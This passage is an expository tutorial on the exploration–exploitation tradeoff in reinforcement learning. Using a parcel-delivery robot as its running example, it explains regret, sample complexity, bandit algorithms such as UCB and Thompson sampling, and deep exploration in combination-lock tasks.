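# The exploration–exploitation tradeoff in reinforcement learning: how much exploration harder tasks need, and when exploring does harm

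## Learning by trial, and what the claim says

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trying actions and measuring the reward that follows. Nobody supplies the right answer in advance, and the program shifts towards the actions that have worked best so far. At every step it can take the action with the best record or one it has tried too few times to judge. This conflict is called the exploration–exploitation tradeoff. Control engineers encountered it around 1960, when Alexander Feldbaum described controllers that have to steer an unfamiliar system while experimenting on it.

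A common belief is that harder tasks need more exploration. Testing it requires saying what counts as exploration, how to measure it, and what makes a task hard.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a depot to one customer across town. It earns a reward of 1 if the parcel arrives within half an hour and 0 otherwise. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the standard terms at length. The robot's control program is the agent, and the town is its environment. The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, in this case the junction where the robot stands and the minutes since it left the depot. An action is a choice of street. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. An episode is one delivery attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the customer or time runs out.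 The horizon, H, is the number of steps in an episode, which is twenty in this example.

A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The Markov assumption is that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The assumption still holds if the bridge is slower at ten past than at five past, because the state includes the time. If a low battery slowed the robot down, the state would have to include the battery level as well.

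The value of a policy is the average total reward it earns per episode, which for this robot is the fraction of parcels that arrive on time. If the robot knew the transition probabilities and the town were small enough to list every state, it could compute the best policy without leaving the depot. Because it does not know these probabilities, it has to learn by driving.

After thirty deliveries the robot might have taken the main road 25 times and arrived on time 20 times (80 per cent), and taken the canal path five times and arrived on time three times (60 per cent). Exploitation means taking the main road again. But five trips are little evidence, and a path with a true rate of 90 per cent would still produce three or fewer successes in five about one time in twelve. If that happened, a robot that always chose the route with the better record would almost certainly stay on the main road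 for good, and nothing in its later experience would correct the mistake. Exploration means taking the canal path to learn more about it. The distinction is not entirely sharp, since each trip down the main road also adds to that road's record. A workable convention is to count a trial as exploratory when the learner passes over the option it currently rates best in order to improve its estimates.

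### Regret and sample complexity

The right amount of exploration depends on what the learner is for. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes two main conventions for comparing learning methods, and the same behaviour scores quite differently under each.

Regret adds up what the learner loses while it learns. Write V* for the value of the best policy and V_k for the value of the policy in use during episode k. After K episodes,

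Regret(K) = (V* − V_1) + (V* − V_2) + … + (V* − V_K).

If the best policy delivers 90 per cent of parcels on time and the robot uses one that delivers 80 per cent for a thousand episodes, its regret is 100 parcels. A learner that permanently settles on an inferior policy accumulates regret in proportion to the number of episodes, K. Theorists therefore look for methods whose regret grows more slowly than K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

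Sample complexity does not count those losses. It starts from a tolerance ε and a permitted failure probability δ. A policy is satisfactory, or ε-optimal, if its value is at most ε below V*. In the definition from *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (2020), the learner has a rule for choosing each episode's policy, a rule for when to stop, and a final guess at the best policy. The guess must be ε-optimal with probability at least 1 − δ, and the sample complexity is the number of episodes before the learner stops. With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, the robot's method must, with probability at least 0.95, return a policy that delivers at least 88 per cent of parcels on time. The literature calls such guarantees PAC, for "probably approximately correct".

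The right measure depends on how much harm mistakes do during the trials. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, contrast a medical trial for a severe disease with the testing of cosmetic creams. Everyone in the medical trial is ill and the test is also their treatment, so each wrong choice can harm a patient and regret should be kept low. A cosmetics company tests its creams before it sells any, so the quality of the cream it brings to market is what matters. The robot could be in either position, since it might learn on customers' parcels by day or on empty boxes at night.

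A learner with low regret must be using good policies most of the time, so it also produces a satisfactory one. Suppose its regret after K episodes is at most √(CK) for some constant C. Its average loss per episode is then at most √(C/K). If we pick one of the K policies at random, the chance that it loses more than 1/δ times the average is at most δ, by Markov's inequality. C/(ε²δ²) episodes are therefore enough to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. On the least favourable MDP, methods of this kind do nearly as well as possible. According to *Closing the Log Gap* (2026), the best guarantees for finding a good policy are within logarithmic factors of the theoretical minimum.

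On particular tasks, though, the by-product can arrive very late. Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson (2021), in *Beyond No Regret*, give an example that translates easily to the robot. The main road is the best way out of the depot and leads to the north junction, except that on a fraction p of days a closure diverts the robot to the south junction. The canal path is a worse start and always leads to the south junction. There the robot must choose between two streets whose values differ by Δ, and telling them apart takes on the order of 1/Δ² visits. A learner that keeps its regret low will mostly take the main road. It sees the south junction in only about pK of its K episodes, and so needs on the order of 1/(pΔ²) episodes. A learner that takes the canal path on purpose, and accepts the late parcels, needs about 1/Δ². With p = 0.01 and Δ = 0.1, and leaving constants aside, that is 10,000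 episodes against 100. (Both learners also have to sort out the north junction, at the same cost to each.)

A junction where the robot ends up one day in a hundred matters little to anyone content with a tolerance of 0.01, because taking the wrong street there loses only pΔ, or 0.001 of a parcel per delivery. It matters when somebody needs the exactly best policy or a very small ε. Wagenmaker and colleagues also construct a family of tasks with S states in which, once ε is small enough, every low-regret learner needs at least on the order of S/ε episodes. Their algorithm, MOCA, finds the best policy in a number of episodes that is polynomial in S and does not grow as ε shrinks further. It heads for the states where it has the least data, even if the route there is poor.

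The conflict does not depend on long episodes. Bubeck and colleagues proved a version of it for tasks in which an episode is a single choice among fixed options. To make the expected shortfall of the final recommendation fall at the fastest rate, a learner with n trials has to give every option a number of trials proportional to n. To keep regret lowest, it should give each inferior option only a number proportional to the logarithm of n. Over 10,000 trials that is thousands of trials for an inferior option as against some multiple of nine. Their theorem covers three or more options that either succeed or fail. If a method guarantees regret of at most a constant times g(n), then for some ordering of the options the expected shortfall of its recommendation is at least

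(Δ/2) · e^(−D·g(n)),

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the runner-up and D is a constant. The lower the regret, the higher this floor. It is a statement about the long run, however. For small and moderate n, Bubeck and colleagues found that strategies with low regret can end in better recommendations than an even spread of trials. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) adds that in certain one-step problems no method can combine the smallest possible number of trials with regret that grows more slowly than the number of trials, because the most informative actions are also costly ones.

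So the same task can need two different amounts of exploration, depending on whether losses during learning count.

### "Harder tasks need more exploration"

The claim is also ambiguous. It can mean that a harder task needs more exploratory trials in total, a larger share of trials spent exploring, or a wider variety of behaviour.

One task can need more trips than another but less variety among them, as two towns show. The first town has only two routes, which get the parcel there on time on 80 and 79 per cent of days. The robot needs on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, trips to tell them apart, all over the same two routes. The second town has a thousand routes, exactly one of which is open, and a single trip settles whether a route is open. The robot needs at most a thousand trips there, a tenth as many, but it may have to try nearly every route.

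The share of trips spent exploring also depends on how long the robot keeps delivering after it has learned. Ten thousand exploratory trips are half of a working life of 20,000 deliveries but one per cent of a working life of a million. In a separate test phase, like the cosmetics company's, every trial is exploratory however hard the task is, so the share is uninformative.

Recent work on language models uses the claim in more than one of these senses. Here a trial is a rollout, one complete attempt at a problem, which is automatically marked right or wrong. *DARE* (2026) treats the claim as one about totals, and its training method gives hard problems more rollouts to raise the chance that at least one is correct. *Efficient RLVR Scheduling via Graph-Structured Online Difficulty Estimation* (2026) likewise argues against giving every problem the same number of rollouts, because easy problems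 receive redundant ones while "difficult but learnable" problems may receive too few. The word "learnable" matters because extra attempts don't help with a problem the model cannot solve at all.

In *The Model Knows Another Way*, Cui, Long and colleagues (2026) found that on difficult problems a model's rollouts often cluster around one line of reasoning and miss other strategies the model can use. Their method keeps the number of rollouts fixed and steers some of them towards those other strategies. It improved reasoning in models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which is evidence that variety can help without more rollouts.

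There is less evidence about what share of training trials should go to exploration. The closest result, in *Clearing the Fog* (2026), is about how a trained agent behaves during a task, not how to divide up its training trials. The paper sorts tasks by how well a baseline agent did on them. The baseline hardly explored at any level of difficulty. An agent trained with the paper's method, SAFARI, explored more on the harder tasks, where it helped most. On the easiest tasks, it helped less and wasted some effort. A delivery robot explores in a similar way when it stops to read a street map on an unfamiliar route. How often it should stop is a separate question from how many practice deliveries it needed.

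"Harder" is as imprecise as "more". *Success Probability of Exploration* (2016) pointed out that it is not obvious beforehand how difficult a task will be to explore. Some benchmarks thought to be difficult turned out to be fairly easy, and some seemingly impossible tasks were solved by rather simple algorithms. Four sources of difficulty recur in the literature. The options may be close in value or their results noisy, as with the routes at 80 and 79 per cent, so that it takes many trials to tell them apart. Rewards may come late, so that the robot gets a single result at the doorstep for twenty separate choices of street and cannot tell which of them was wrong. There may be a great many states, each of which needs its own data unless experience in one carries over to others. Finally, the starting policy may almost never succeed, which leaves it little to learn from. As *Nudging Beyond the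 Comfort Zone* (2026) puts it for language models, a policy "can only improve on trajectories it has already sampled".

This matters for safety because the formal model resets after every episode, whereas a patient given the wrong treatment may not recover. If harder tasks do need more trials with uncertain outcomes, a learner trained on such a task outside a simulator risks doing more harm, some of it irreversible, before its policy is fit to use.

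## One-step choices: how many trials, and the standard rules for spending them

The simplest task that calls for exploration has a single step. Suppose the robot chooses a route at the depot, cannot switch routes partway, and learns at the end whether the parcel arrived on time. The next delivery starts from the same depot with the same choice of routes. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that look identical but pay out at different rates. As an MDP it has one state and a horizon of 1, so a choice affects later ones only through what the robot learns from it.

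Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, sets out the standard version. The learner has K options and T trials. (From here on, K counts options, not episodes.) Each option gives a reward between 0 and 1 that varies at random around a fixed mean, and the learner sees only the reward of the option it takes. An option's gap Δ is the best option's mean minus its own. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, write expected regret as the sum, over all options, of each option's gap times the expected number of times the learner takes it.

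The calculations below use a town with two routes, where a robot has 10,000 deliveries to make. Parcels arrive on time on 60 per cent of days by the river route and 50 per cent by the hill route. In an easier version, the river route's rate is 90 per cent. The robot doesn't know the rates in either version.

### Telling two options apart

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can stray from the true mean by chance. If s independent measurements all lie in an interval of width w, the probability that their average falls short of the mean by x or more is at most

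e^(−2sx²/w²).

Let the robot take each route s times and pair the trips, the first on the river route with the first on the hill route and so on. The difference within a pair lies between −1 and 1, so w = 2, and its mean is Δ. The robot ends up preferring the wrong route only if the average difference is zero or less, which means that it falls short of its mean by at least Δ. The probability of that is at most e^(−sΔ²/2). Setting this equal to the permitted failure probability δ gives

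s = 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ².

With δ = 0.05, the robot needs about 600 trips on each route when the rates are 0.5 and 0.6, and about 38 on each when they are 0.5 and 0.9. The gap is four times as large in the easier town, so the robot needs about one-sixteenth as many trips. Hoeffding's inequality is conservative because it has to hold for any rewards within the interval. A normal approximation reduces the 600 to about 130, but the number of trips still scales as 1/Δ², since the typical error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials.

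No method of analysing the results avoids this law. Slivkins considers a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability 1/2 + Δ. Any rule that identifies the coin correctly 99 per cent of the time in either case needs more than 1/(16Δ²) flips. The constant makes this a weak bound (about six flips for Δ = 0.1), but it depends on the gap in the same way as the law, because the average evidence in a single flip is proportional to Δ². If one of K options is better than the rest by Δ, finding it takes on the order of K/Δ² trials in total.

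The number of trials needed depends on noise as well as the gap. If one route is always on time and another never is, one trip on each is enough to tell them apart. For rewards with variance σ², the number of trials grows as σ²/Δ², so doubling the standard deviation has the same effect as halving the gap.

### Small gaps are hard to see but cheap to get wrong

If difficulty means a small gap, the number of trials needed rises steeply as tasks get harder. The total reward lost in those trials grows more slowly. This table uses δ = 0.05.

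| Gap | Trips on each route | Parcels lost on the worse route during the test | Parcels lost if the robot takes the worse route 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38 | 15 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | 120 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 600 | 100 |

Halving the gap from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the trips the test needs, but each trip on the worse route loses half as much, so the loss during the test only doubles. The loss from choosing wrongly halves. At a gap of 0.01, the loss during the test would be six times the loss from never learning anything, and the test would need more than the robot's 10,000 deliveries.

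A learner that only needs an ε-optimal choice can stop early. It substitutes its tolerance ε for the gap and takes each route 2 ln(1/δ)/ε² times. With ε = 0.05, that is 2,400 trips per route. If the true gap is larger than 0.05, the robot picks the better route with probability at least 0.95. If the gap is smaller, either route is within the tolerance, so a smaller gap doesn't require more trials.

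### Two limits on regret

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved how much regret a learner must accept on a given task. Their theorem has to exclude one kind of learner. A robot that takes the river route every day has no regret in this town, and enormous regret in a town where the hill route is better. The theorem therefore covers learners whose regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every task. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, Slivkins gives the bound in this form: in the long run, regret is at least about

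ln T × (sum over the inferior options of Δ/KL(μ, μ*)),

where μ is the inferior option's mean, μ* is the best mean, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The divergence measures how fast results from an option with success rate p rule out a rate of q. After n trips on the hill route, the chance that a route with a rate of 0.6 would have produced such a poor record is roughly e^(−n·KL). If the robot wrongly gives up the hill route, it loses an amount proportional to T, so it must reduce the chance of that mistake to about 1/T. That takes about (ln T)/KL trips, which is where the logarithm comes from.

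For the hill route, KL(0.5, 0.6) is about 0.020 and ln 10,000 is 9.2, so the formula gives about 450 trips and a regret of 45 parcels. In the easier town it gives 18 trips and 7 parcels. These figures are a guide, since the theorem describes the limit of very large T. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, point out that algorithms in experiments sometimes have less regret than the formula gives.

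The logarithmic growth of regret also depends on what the learner doesn't know. *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) treats a learner that knows the two reward distributions but not which option has which. Its regret need not grow with T and can stay on the order of 1/Δ. If the robot knows that the better route has a rate of 0.6, it can stay on any route whose record remains near 0.6, without continuing to check the other. If the learner knows the gap but not the best mean, regret again grows logarithmically.

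The second limit applies to the worst task for a fixed number of trials. For any learner there is a task with K options on which its regret over T trials is at least a constant times √(KT). The proof uses tasks where one option is slightly better than the others. On average the learner can give each option T/K trials, which is too few to detect an advantage below about √(K/T). It therefore often chooses a worse option, losing up to √(K/T) on each of T trials, for a total of about √(KT). Ignoring constants, with two routes and 10,000 deliveries, the gap that causes the most regret is around 0.014, and the regret is about 141 parcels.

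The two limits are compatible because Lai and Robbins hold the task fixed as T grows, whereas the √(KT) bound comes from choosing a new, harder task for each T. *KL-UCB-switch* (2018) gives one rule that achieves the best growth rate in both cases.

Together, they show that regret is highest at an intermediate difficulty. The learner detects a large gap quickly. It may never detect a gap far below √(K/T), but its regret then cannot exceed ΔT. With a gap of 0.001, the robot can lose at most 10 parcels in 10,000, so choosing between two nearly indistinguishable routes is an easy task if the goal is only to limit losses.

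### Explore-then-commit

Some exploration has to be deliberate, because a robot that follows the greedy rule, always taking the route with the better record, can settle on the worse route for good. In the previous section's two-route town, this happens if the first trip by the river is late and the first trip by the hill is on time. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and over 10,000 deliveries the mistake makes about 200 more parcels late on average. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses the failure of the greedy rule as the reason for exploring on purpose.

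The most direct approach, explore-then-commit, tries each option N times, then uses the option with the highest average reward for all remaining trials. Ordinary A/B testing works this way, as when a company shows visitors two versions of a web page for a week and then keeps the one that performed better.

Testing sends at most N parcels by the worse route, which adds at most N to the regret. After the test, each average is accurate to within about √(ln T/N), so a wrong commitment adds at most about that much per trial, or T√(ln T/N) in all. The two amounts are roughly equal when N = T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3). With K options, Slivkins obtains a regret of order T^(2/3)(K ln T)^(1/3), which for large T is well above √(KT).

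For 10,000 deliveries, this N is about 970, whichever town the robot is in. With a gap of 0.1, the robot loses 97 parcels during the test, which is reasonable. With a gap of 0.4, it loses nearly 390, although a hundred trips on each route would have cut the chance of error to about one in 3,000. A fixed-length test wastes the most parcels on the easy task because it runs just as long as it would on a hard one.

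The robot can instead end the test when the results allow it. Garivier and colleagues worked out what this gains for two options whose rewards follow a normal distribution with variance 1. In the long run the lowest achievable regret is ln T/Δ multiplied by one of these constants:

| Strategy | Gap known | Gap unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Test of fixed length, then commit | 4 | no fixed length works |
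| Test that ends when the data allow, then commit | 1 | 4 |
| No separate phases | 1/2 | 2 |

A flexible stopping point cuts regret by a factor of four when the learner knows the gap. When the learner doesn't know it, a flexible test can still achieve logarithmic regret across all tasks, but no fixed N can. The test stops when the difference between the averages exceeds a threshold that falls as the data accumulate, so it adapts to the task's difficulty and tends to run longer when the options are closer.

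Committing for good still doubles the regret in both columns, because a committed learner cannot respond if the winner's later results are disappointing, so it has to be surer before it stops testing. The factor of two applies when the test phase alternates between the two options. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) notes that if the test phase could use any sampling rule, a method that never commits would also qualify, and the penalty would disappear.

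Separate phases are practical when results come in batches, as in clinical trials, because the learner needs the outcomes only when it switches. *Double Explore-then-Commit* (2020) examines whether a few more stages can recover the lost factor while keeping that advantage. With more than two options, a related method called Successive Elimination tries all the remaining options in turn. It drops an option once the highest plausible estimate of its average reward is below the lowest plausible estimate for another option.

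### ε-greedy

The ε-greedy rule spreads its exploration over the whole run. On each trial it takes an option at random with probability ε and otherwise the one with the best average so far. (This ε is a rate of random trials and has nothing to do with the tolerance ε.)

With ε fixed at 0.1, about 1,000 of the robot's 10,000 trips are random, and half of those take the hill route. The robot loses 50 parcels on these hill trips if the gap is 0.1 and 200 if it is 0.4, not counting losses from deliveries when its averages rank the routes wrongly. The random trips continue even after the averages have made clear which route is better, so over a million deliveries the robot would lose 5,000 parcels at a gap of 0.1. Regret under a fixed ε is therefore proportional to T, as it is for the greedy rule, although at a much lower rate.

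Lowering ε over time removes this defect. Slivkins gives a schedule in which ε falls as t^(−1/3), multiplied by a factor that depends on K and ln t. This guarantees regret of order t^(2/3)(K ln t)^(1/3) after every trial t. Unlike with a fixed-length test, the learner doesn't need to know in advance how many trials there will be. In the two-route town, a learner following this schedule explores on roughly 1,700 of the first 10,000 trips.

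A faster decay, ε = c/t, would keep the number of random trials logarithmic in T. But the learner needs on the order of ln T/Δ² random trials, so c has to be about 1/Δ². If c is too small, the learner can stay with the wrong option for a very long time, and if c is too large, the learner wastes trials on unnecessary exploration. So the right schedule depends on the gap Δ, which the learner is trying to find out.

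The random trials are also spread evenly over all the options, including those already known to be bad. If eight of the town's ten routes are obviously hopeless, 80% of the exploration goes to those eight and only 20% to the two still in doubt. This is called undirected exploration, and it does far worse in tasks with many steps, where one random action seldom leads anywhere new.

### Softmax

Softmax, or Boltzmann exploration, replaces the all-or-nothing choice with graded probabilities. It takes each option with a probability proportional to

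e^(average/τ),

where τ is a setting called the temperature. As *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) describes, the rule is greedy at τ = 0 and approaches a uniformly random choice as τ grows.

With τ = 0.1 and averages close to the true rates, the robot takes the hill route on 27 per cent of trips when the gap is 0.1 and on under 2 per cent when it is 0.4. Softmax therefore explores more when the options look similar and spends few trials on those that look much worse. But at a fixed temperature it never stops exploring. Over 10,000 deliveries the robot would lose about 270 parcels in the harder town and 70 in the easier one, and the loss would keep growing in proportion to T. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* still used fixed temperatures in its experiments, because earlier tests had found no practical advantage in lowering them.

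In theory the temperature has to fall, but Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that it is very hard to choose how fast. If 1/τ grows as 2 ln t and the gap is 0.1, even a robot with perfectly accurate averages would still take the hill route on 14 per cent of trips around the ten-thousandth delivery. If 1/τ instead stays above 2 ln t from the beginning, regret can grow in proportion to T. The paper shows this with a two-option task. One option always pays 1/2, and the other pays either 0 or 1 but is better on average. The better option's first few trials may all pay 0, and the falling temperature then cuts its chance of another trial so quickly that it may never get one. The paper concludes that any schedule that moves the temperature in one direction only will either explore for too long or commit too early.

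Softmax's underlying fault is that it uses the averages but ignores how much data is behind them. An average of 0 after two trials counts as much as an average of 0 after two thousand. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues judge the usual form of softmax to be no better than ε-greedy at keeping regret low. Softmax is equivalent to adding random noise of equal spread to every average and choosing the option with the largest total. They instead make the noise for each option proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has tried it. This version's regret is of order K(ln T)²/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap, and at most of order √(KT) ln K on any task. The learner does not need to know the gap.

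Two other results limit the criticism. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) shows that a learner converges to the best option when it applies softmax to adjustable preferences and updates them in small steps after each reward. According to *Annealed Softmax Greedy in Many-Armed Bayesian Bandits* (2026), a softmax rule that ignores uncertainty can do almost as well as the greedy rule when a great many options are nearly optimal. Missing the best option matters little in that setting because many others are almost as good.

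### Upper confidence bounds

Upper-confidence-bound methods build the amount of data into the choice. The best-known one, UCB1, tries every option once. After t trials it computes for each option

average + √(2 ln t/n),

where n is the number of times the learner has tried that option, and it takes the option with the highest total. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the principle as optimism in the face of uncertainty: the learner acts as if each option were as good as the data plausibly allow.

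In the previous section's thirty deliveries, the main road had 20 successes in 25 trips and the canal path had 3 in 5. The rule gives the main road a score of 0.80 + 0.52 = 1.32 and the canal path 0.60 + 1.17 = 1.77, so the robot takes the canal path next, despite its poorer record. An option can score highest because its average, the first term, is high or because the learner has tried it little, which makes the second term large. Each further trip on an option shrinks its second term, so the learner stops choosing it for a while if it keeps doing poorly. The logarithm slowly raises the scores of neglected options, so each of them eventually gets another trial.

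The added term, or bonus, comes from Hoeffding's inequality. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) explains it as a high-probability limit on the difference between an option's average and its true mean. For n trials, the chance that the average is too low by √(2 ln t/n) or more is at most 1/t⁴. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that the proof must account for n depending on earlier results. For example, a learner that takes an option a third time only if the first two trials gave no reward doesn't have a fair sample. The usual solution is to show that the limit holds for every possible n at once.

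The regret guarantee then follows. Suppose all the averages are within their limits and the robot takes the hill route. Then the hill route's score is at least the river route's score, which is at least the river route's true mean. The hill route's score is also at most its true mean plus twice its bonus. Twice the bonus is therefore at least Δ, which requires n to be at most 8 ln T/Δ². Multiplying this bound on n by Δ gives a regret of at most about 8 ln T/Δ for each inferior option, which depends on T and Δ in the same way as Lai and Robbins's lower bound.

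Slivkins derives a guarantee that does not depend on the gaps by dividing the options at a threshold gap x. The learner loses at most xT in total from options with gaps below x, however often it takes them, and on the order of (ln T)/x from each of the others. With the best choice of x, the total loss is of order √(KT ln T), which is close to the worst-case limit. This holds even if the learner does not identify the small gaps correctly.

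UCB1 adapts its exploration without needing the gap as an input. If the averages equal the true rates, the two scores balance when the robot has made about 880 of its 10,000 trips on the hill route in the harder town, and about 94 in the easier one. Lai and Robbins's formula gives lower numbers, 450 and 18. *Kullback-Leibler upper confidence bounds for optimal sequential allocation* (2012) describes UCB as very robust but potentially far from optimal. The robot's scores of 1.32 and 1.77 are one sign of this, since no success rate can exceed 1. The bonus allows for the widest spread that rewards between 0 and 1 can have, and many options vary less than that. KL-UCB, the method of *The KL-UCB Algorithm for Bounded Stochastic Bandits and Beyond* (2011), replaces the bonus with a limit based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and matches the lower bound for rewards that are either 0 or 1.

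UCB1 also fails when there are more options than trials, because it has to try each option once before it compares any.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed the oldest of these rules in 1933, with clinical trials in mind. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each option's true mean. On each trial it draws one value from every distribution, takes the option with the highest draw, and updates that option's distribution with the result. It therefore takes each option with the probability that the option is the best, given the results so far.

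When each trial either succeeds or fails, a common starting point is to treat every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *a* successes and *b* failures, the success rate then has a Beta distribution with parameters *a* + 1 and *b* + 1. The main road's 20 successes in 25 trials give a narrow distribution centred near 0.78, and the canal path's 3 in 5 give a wide one centred near 0.57. The canal path's draw is higher, and the robot therefore takes that path, on about 15 per cent of deliveries, whereas UCB1 would have taken it for certain.

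The robot explores less as the distributions narrow. With a gap of 0.4, they soon barely overlap and the robot almost stops taking the worse route, whereas they overlap for hundreds of trips if the gap is 0.1. Nobody has to set a schedule or a temperature. According to Slivkins, a version of the rule comes arbitrarily close to Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including its constant. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues report that a version with normal distributions also has regret of at most order √(KT ln K) on any task.

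This rule can fail when its starting distribution is badly wrong. Suppose the robot begins with a belief about the river route equivalent to 10 successes in 100 trips, perhaps because somebody entered data from a winter when the river was in flood. Once the hill route has an established success rate near 0.5, the chance that the river route's draw exceeds the hill route's is far below one in a billion. Only trips on the river route could correct the belief, and the robot will not take that route again in any realistic working life.

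A learner that needs only a satisfactory option may also explore far more than it has to. Suppose it has found an option that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, and has 1,000 untried options whose success rates are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Thompson sampling draws a possible success rate for each option and tries the one with the highest draw. While hundreds of options remain untried, at least one of their draws will almost certainly exceed 0.95, so the learner keeps switching to new options until it has tried most of them. If any option within 0.05 of the best was acceptable, it could have stayed with the one it had already found. In a bandit, each extra trial affects only the reward from that trial, but in an environment with traps it can also reduce later rewards.

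## Long tasks with late rewards

Every trial of a bandit gives the learner some information about the option it took. In a task with many steps and a reward only at the end, the learner can go thousands of episodes without a reward, and until it gets one it has nothing to exploit. The standard example is the combination lock.

Suppose the delivery robot must pass through H junctions to reach the customer, with A streets leading out of each. At each junction, one street leads to the next junction, or to the customer if the junction is the last. The others join a ring road that returns the robot to the depot and ends the episode. The reward is 1 if the parcel reaches the customer and 0 otherwise. Nothing happens at random, and every junction has a sign, so the robot always knows where it is.

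If a delivery robot must pick the one correct street out of A at each of H junctions, choosing at random succeeds with probability 1/A^H, so its first delivery takes A^H episodes on average. With two streets at each of 20 junctions, that is 1,048,576 episodes, or nearly three years at a thousand attempts a day, and each extra junction doubles the time. Langford shows in *Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that in a chain of S states with A actions each, where a wrong action leads back to the beginning, a learner that explores by taking occasional random actions can need on the order of A^S of them to find a satisfactory policy.

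Every record is zero until the first delivery, so following the best record doesn't help and can make the wait much longer. Suppose an ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.1 settles ties by taking the left-hand street, and that street is wrong at ten of the 20 junctions. The robot takes the other street with probability 0.05 at each junction. Its chance of delivering the parcel in a given episode is 0.05^10 × 0.95^10, or about one in 17 trillion.

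### A small lock, worked by hand

With three streets (left, straight on and right) at each of four junctions, there are 3^4 = 81 possible sequences, and a random robot needs 81 episodes on average. Now let the robot remember where each street led. It repeats the choices that took it forward, and at the first junction where it doesn't know the way it tries a new street, in the order left, straight on, right. If the correct sequence is straight on, right, left, straight on, the search goes like this:

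| Episode | Streets taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | wrong at junction 1 |
| 2 | straight on, left | wrong at junction 2 |
| 3 | straight on, straight on | wrong at junction 2 |
| 4 | straight on, right, left, left | wrong at junction 4 |
| 5 | straight on, right, left, straight on | parcel delivered |

Each failure rules out one street at one junction, and there are only H(A − 1) wrong streets. The robot therefore delivers its parcel by episode H(A − 1) + 1, which is the ninth episode here and the 21st on the route with 20 junctions and two streets at each. Doubling that route to 40 junctions raises the limit to 41 episodes and the average for random play to about a trillion.

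This works only because the robot can see how far it got. If it learned only whether the parcel arrived, each complete sequence would be a separate option in a bandit with 2^20 options. Remembering past failures would then only halve the average wait, to about 524,000 episodes.

### Planning a route to the unknown

The robot has to drive through 19 junctions where it has nothing more to learn before it can test a street at the 20th. A rule that scores each action by what it immediately reveals gives the robot no reason to do that. If the robot runs a separate copy of UCB1 at every junction, then while all rewards are zero, each copy picks the street with fewer trials, so the robot alternates between the two streets at each junction. It reaches the second junction on every other trip, the third on every fourth, and the 20th only once in 524,288 trips.

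Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) describe deep exploration in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*. A learner that explores deeply values an action both for what it reveals immediately and for what it lets the learner find out later. It may accept losses over many steps to reach one informative trial.

Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, proved that such planning avoids exponential waits in general. Their algorithm, E3 (Explicit Explore or Exploit), estimates rewards and transition probabilities from its data and treats a state as known once it has enough data there. It then plans within this estimated MDP. If it can do well enough by staying among known states, it exploits. Otherwise, it follows a policy that heads for an unknown state.

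According to Langford, E3 needs on the order of S²A exploratory actions in an MDP with S states and A actions, which is the number of entries in a table of transition probabilities. Delayed Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state and keeps no model of the transitions, needs only on the order of SA. With 100 states and two actions, S²A is 20,000 and SA is 200. No algorithm can do better than SA on every MDP, since a policy may need a separate entry for each action in each state. E3 remains useful because the number of exploratory actions Delayed Q-learning needs grows faster as the tolerance shrinks and the horizon lengthens.

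*R-MAX* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) replaces E3's explicit choice between exploring and exploiting with optimism. Its learner begins with a model in which every action in every state returns the largest possible reward, and it always follows the best policy in its current model. Once the learner has tried every action in a state at least m times, it counts the state as known and replaces the optimistic values there with its estimates (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020, appendix to *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*).

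In the lock, m can be 1 because nothing is random. Suppose the robot has tried both streets at each of the first 12 junctions and neither street at the 13th. In its model, the 13th junction is worth the maximum reward of 1. The correct street at the 12th junction leads there, so it is also worth 1, while the other street leads to the ring road and is worth 0. Working backwards gives the correct street at every earlier junction a value of 1. The best policy in the model is therefore to drive through the 12 known junctions and try a street at the 13th. If that street is wrong, the robot corrects the model and plans again.

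This backward calculation is called value iteration. R-max's imagined reward vanishes all at once when a state becomes known. UCBVI, or upper confidence bound value iteration, the method of *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), instead uses a bonus that shrinks gradually, as in UCB1. Before each episode it estimates the transition probabilities from its counts and adds a bonus b to the reward of every action in every state. It then starts from the last step and computes, for each earlier step h,

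Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + b_h(s, a) + the average of V_{h+1} over the estimated next states,

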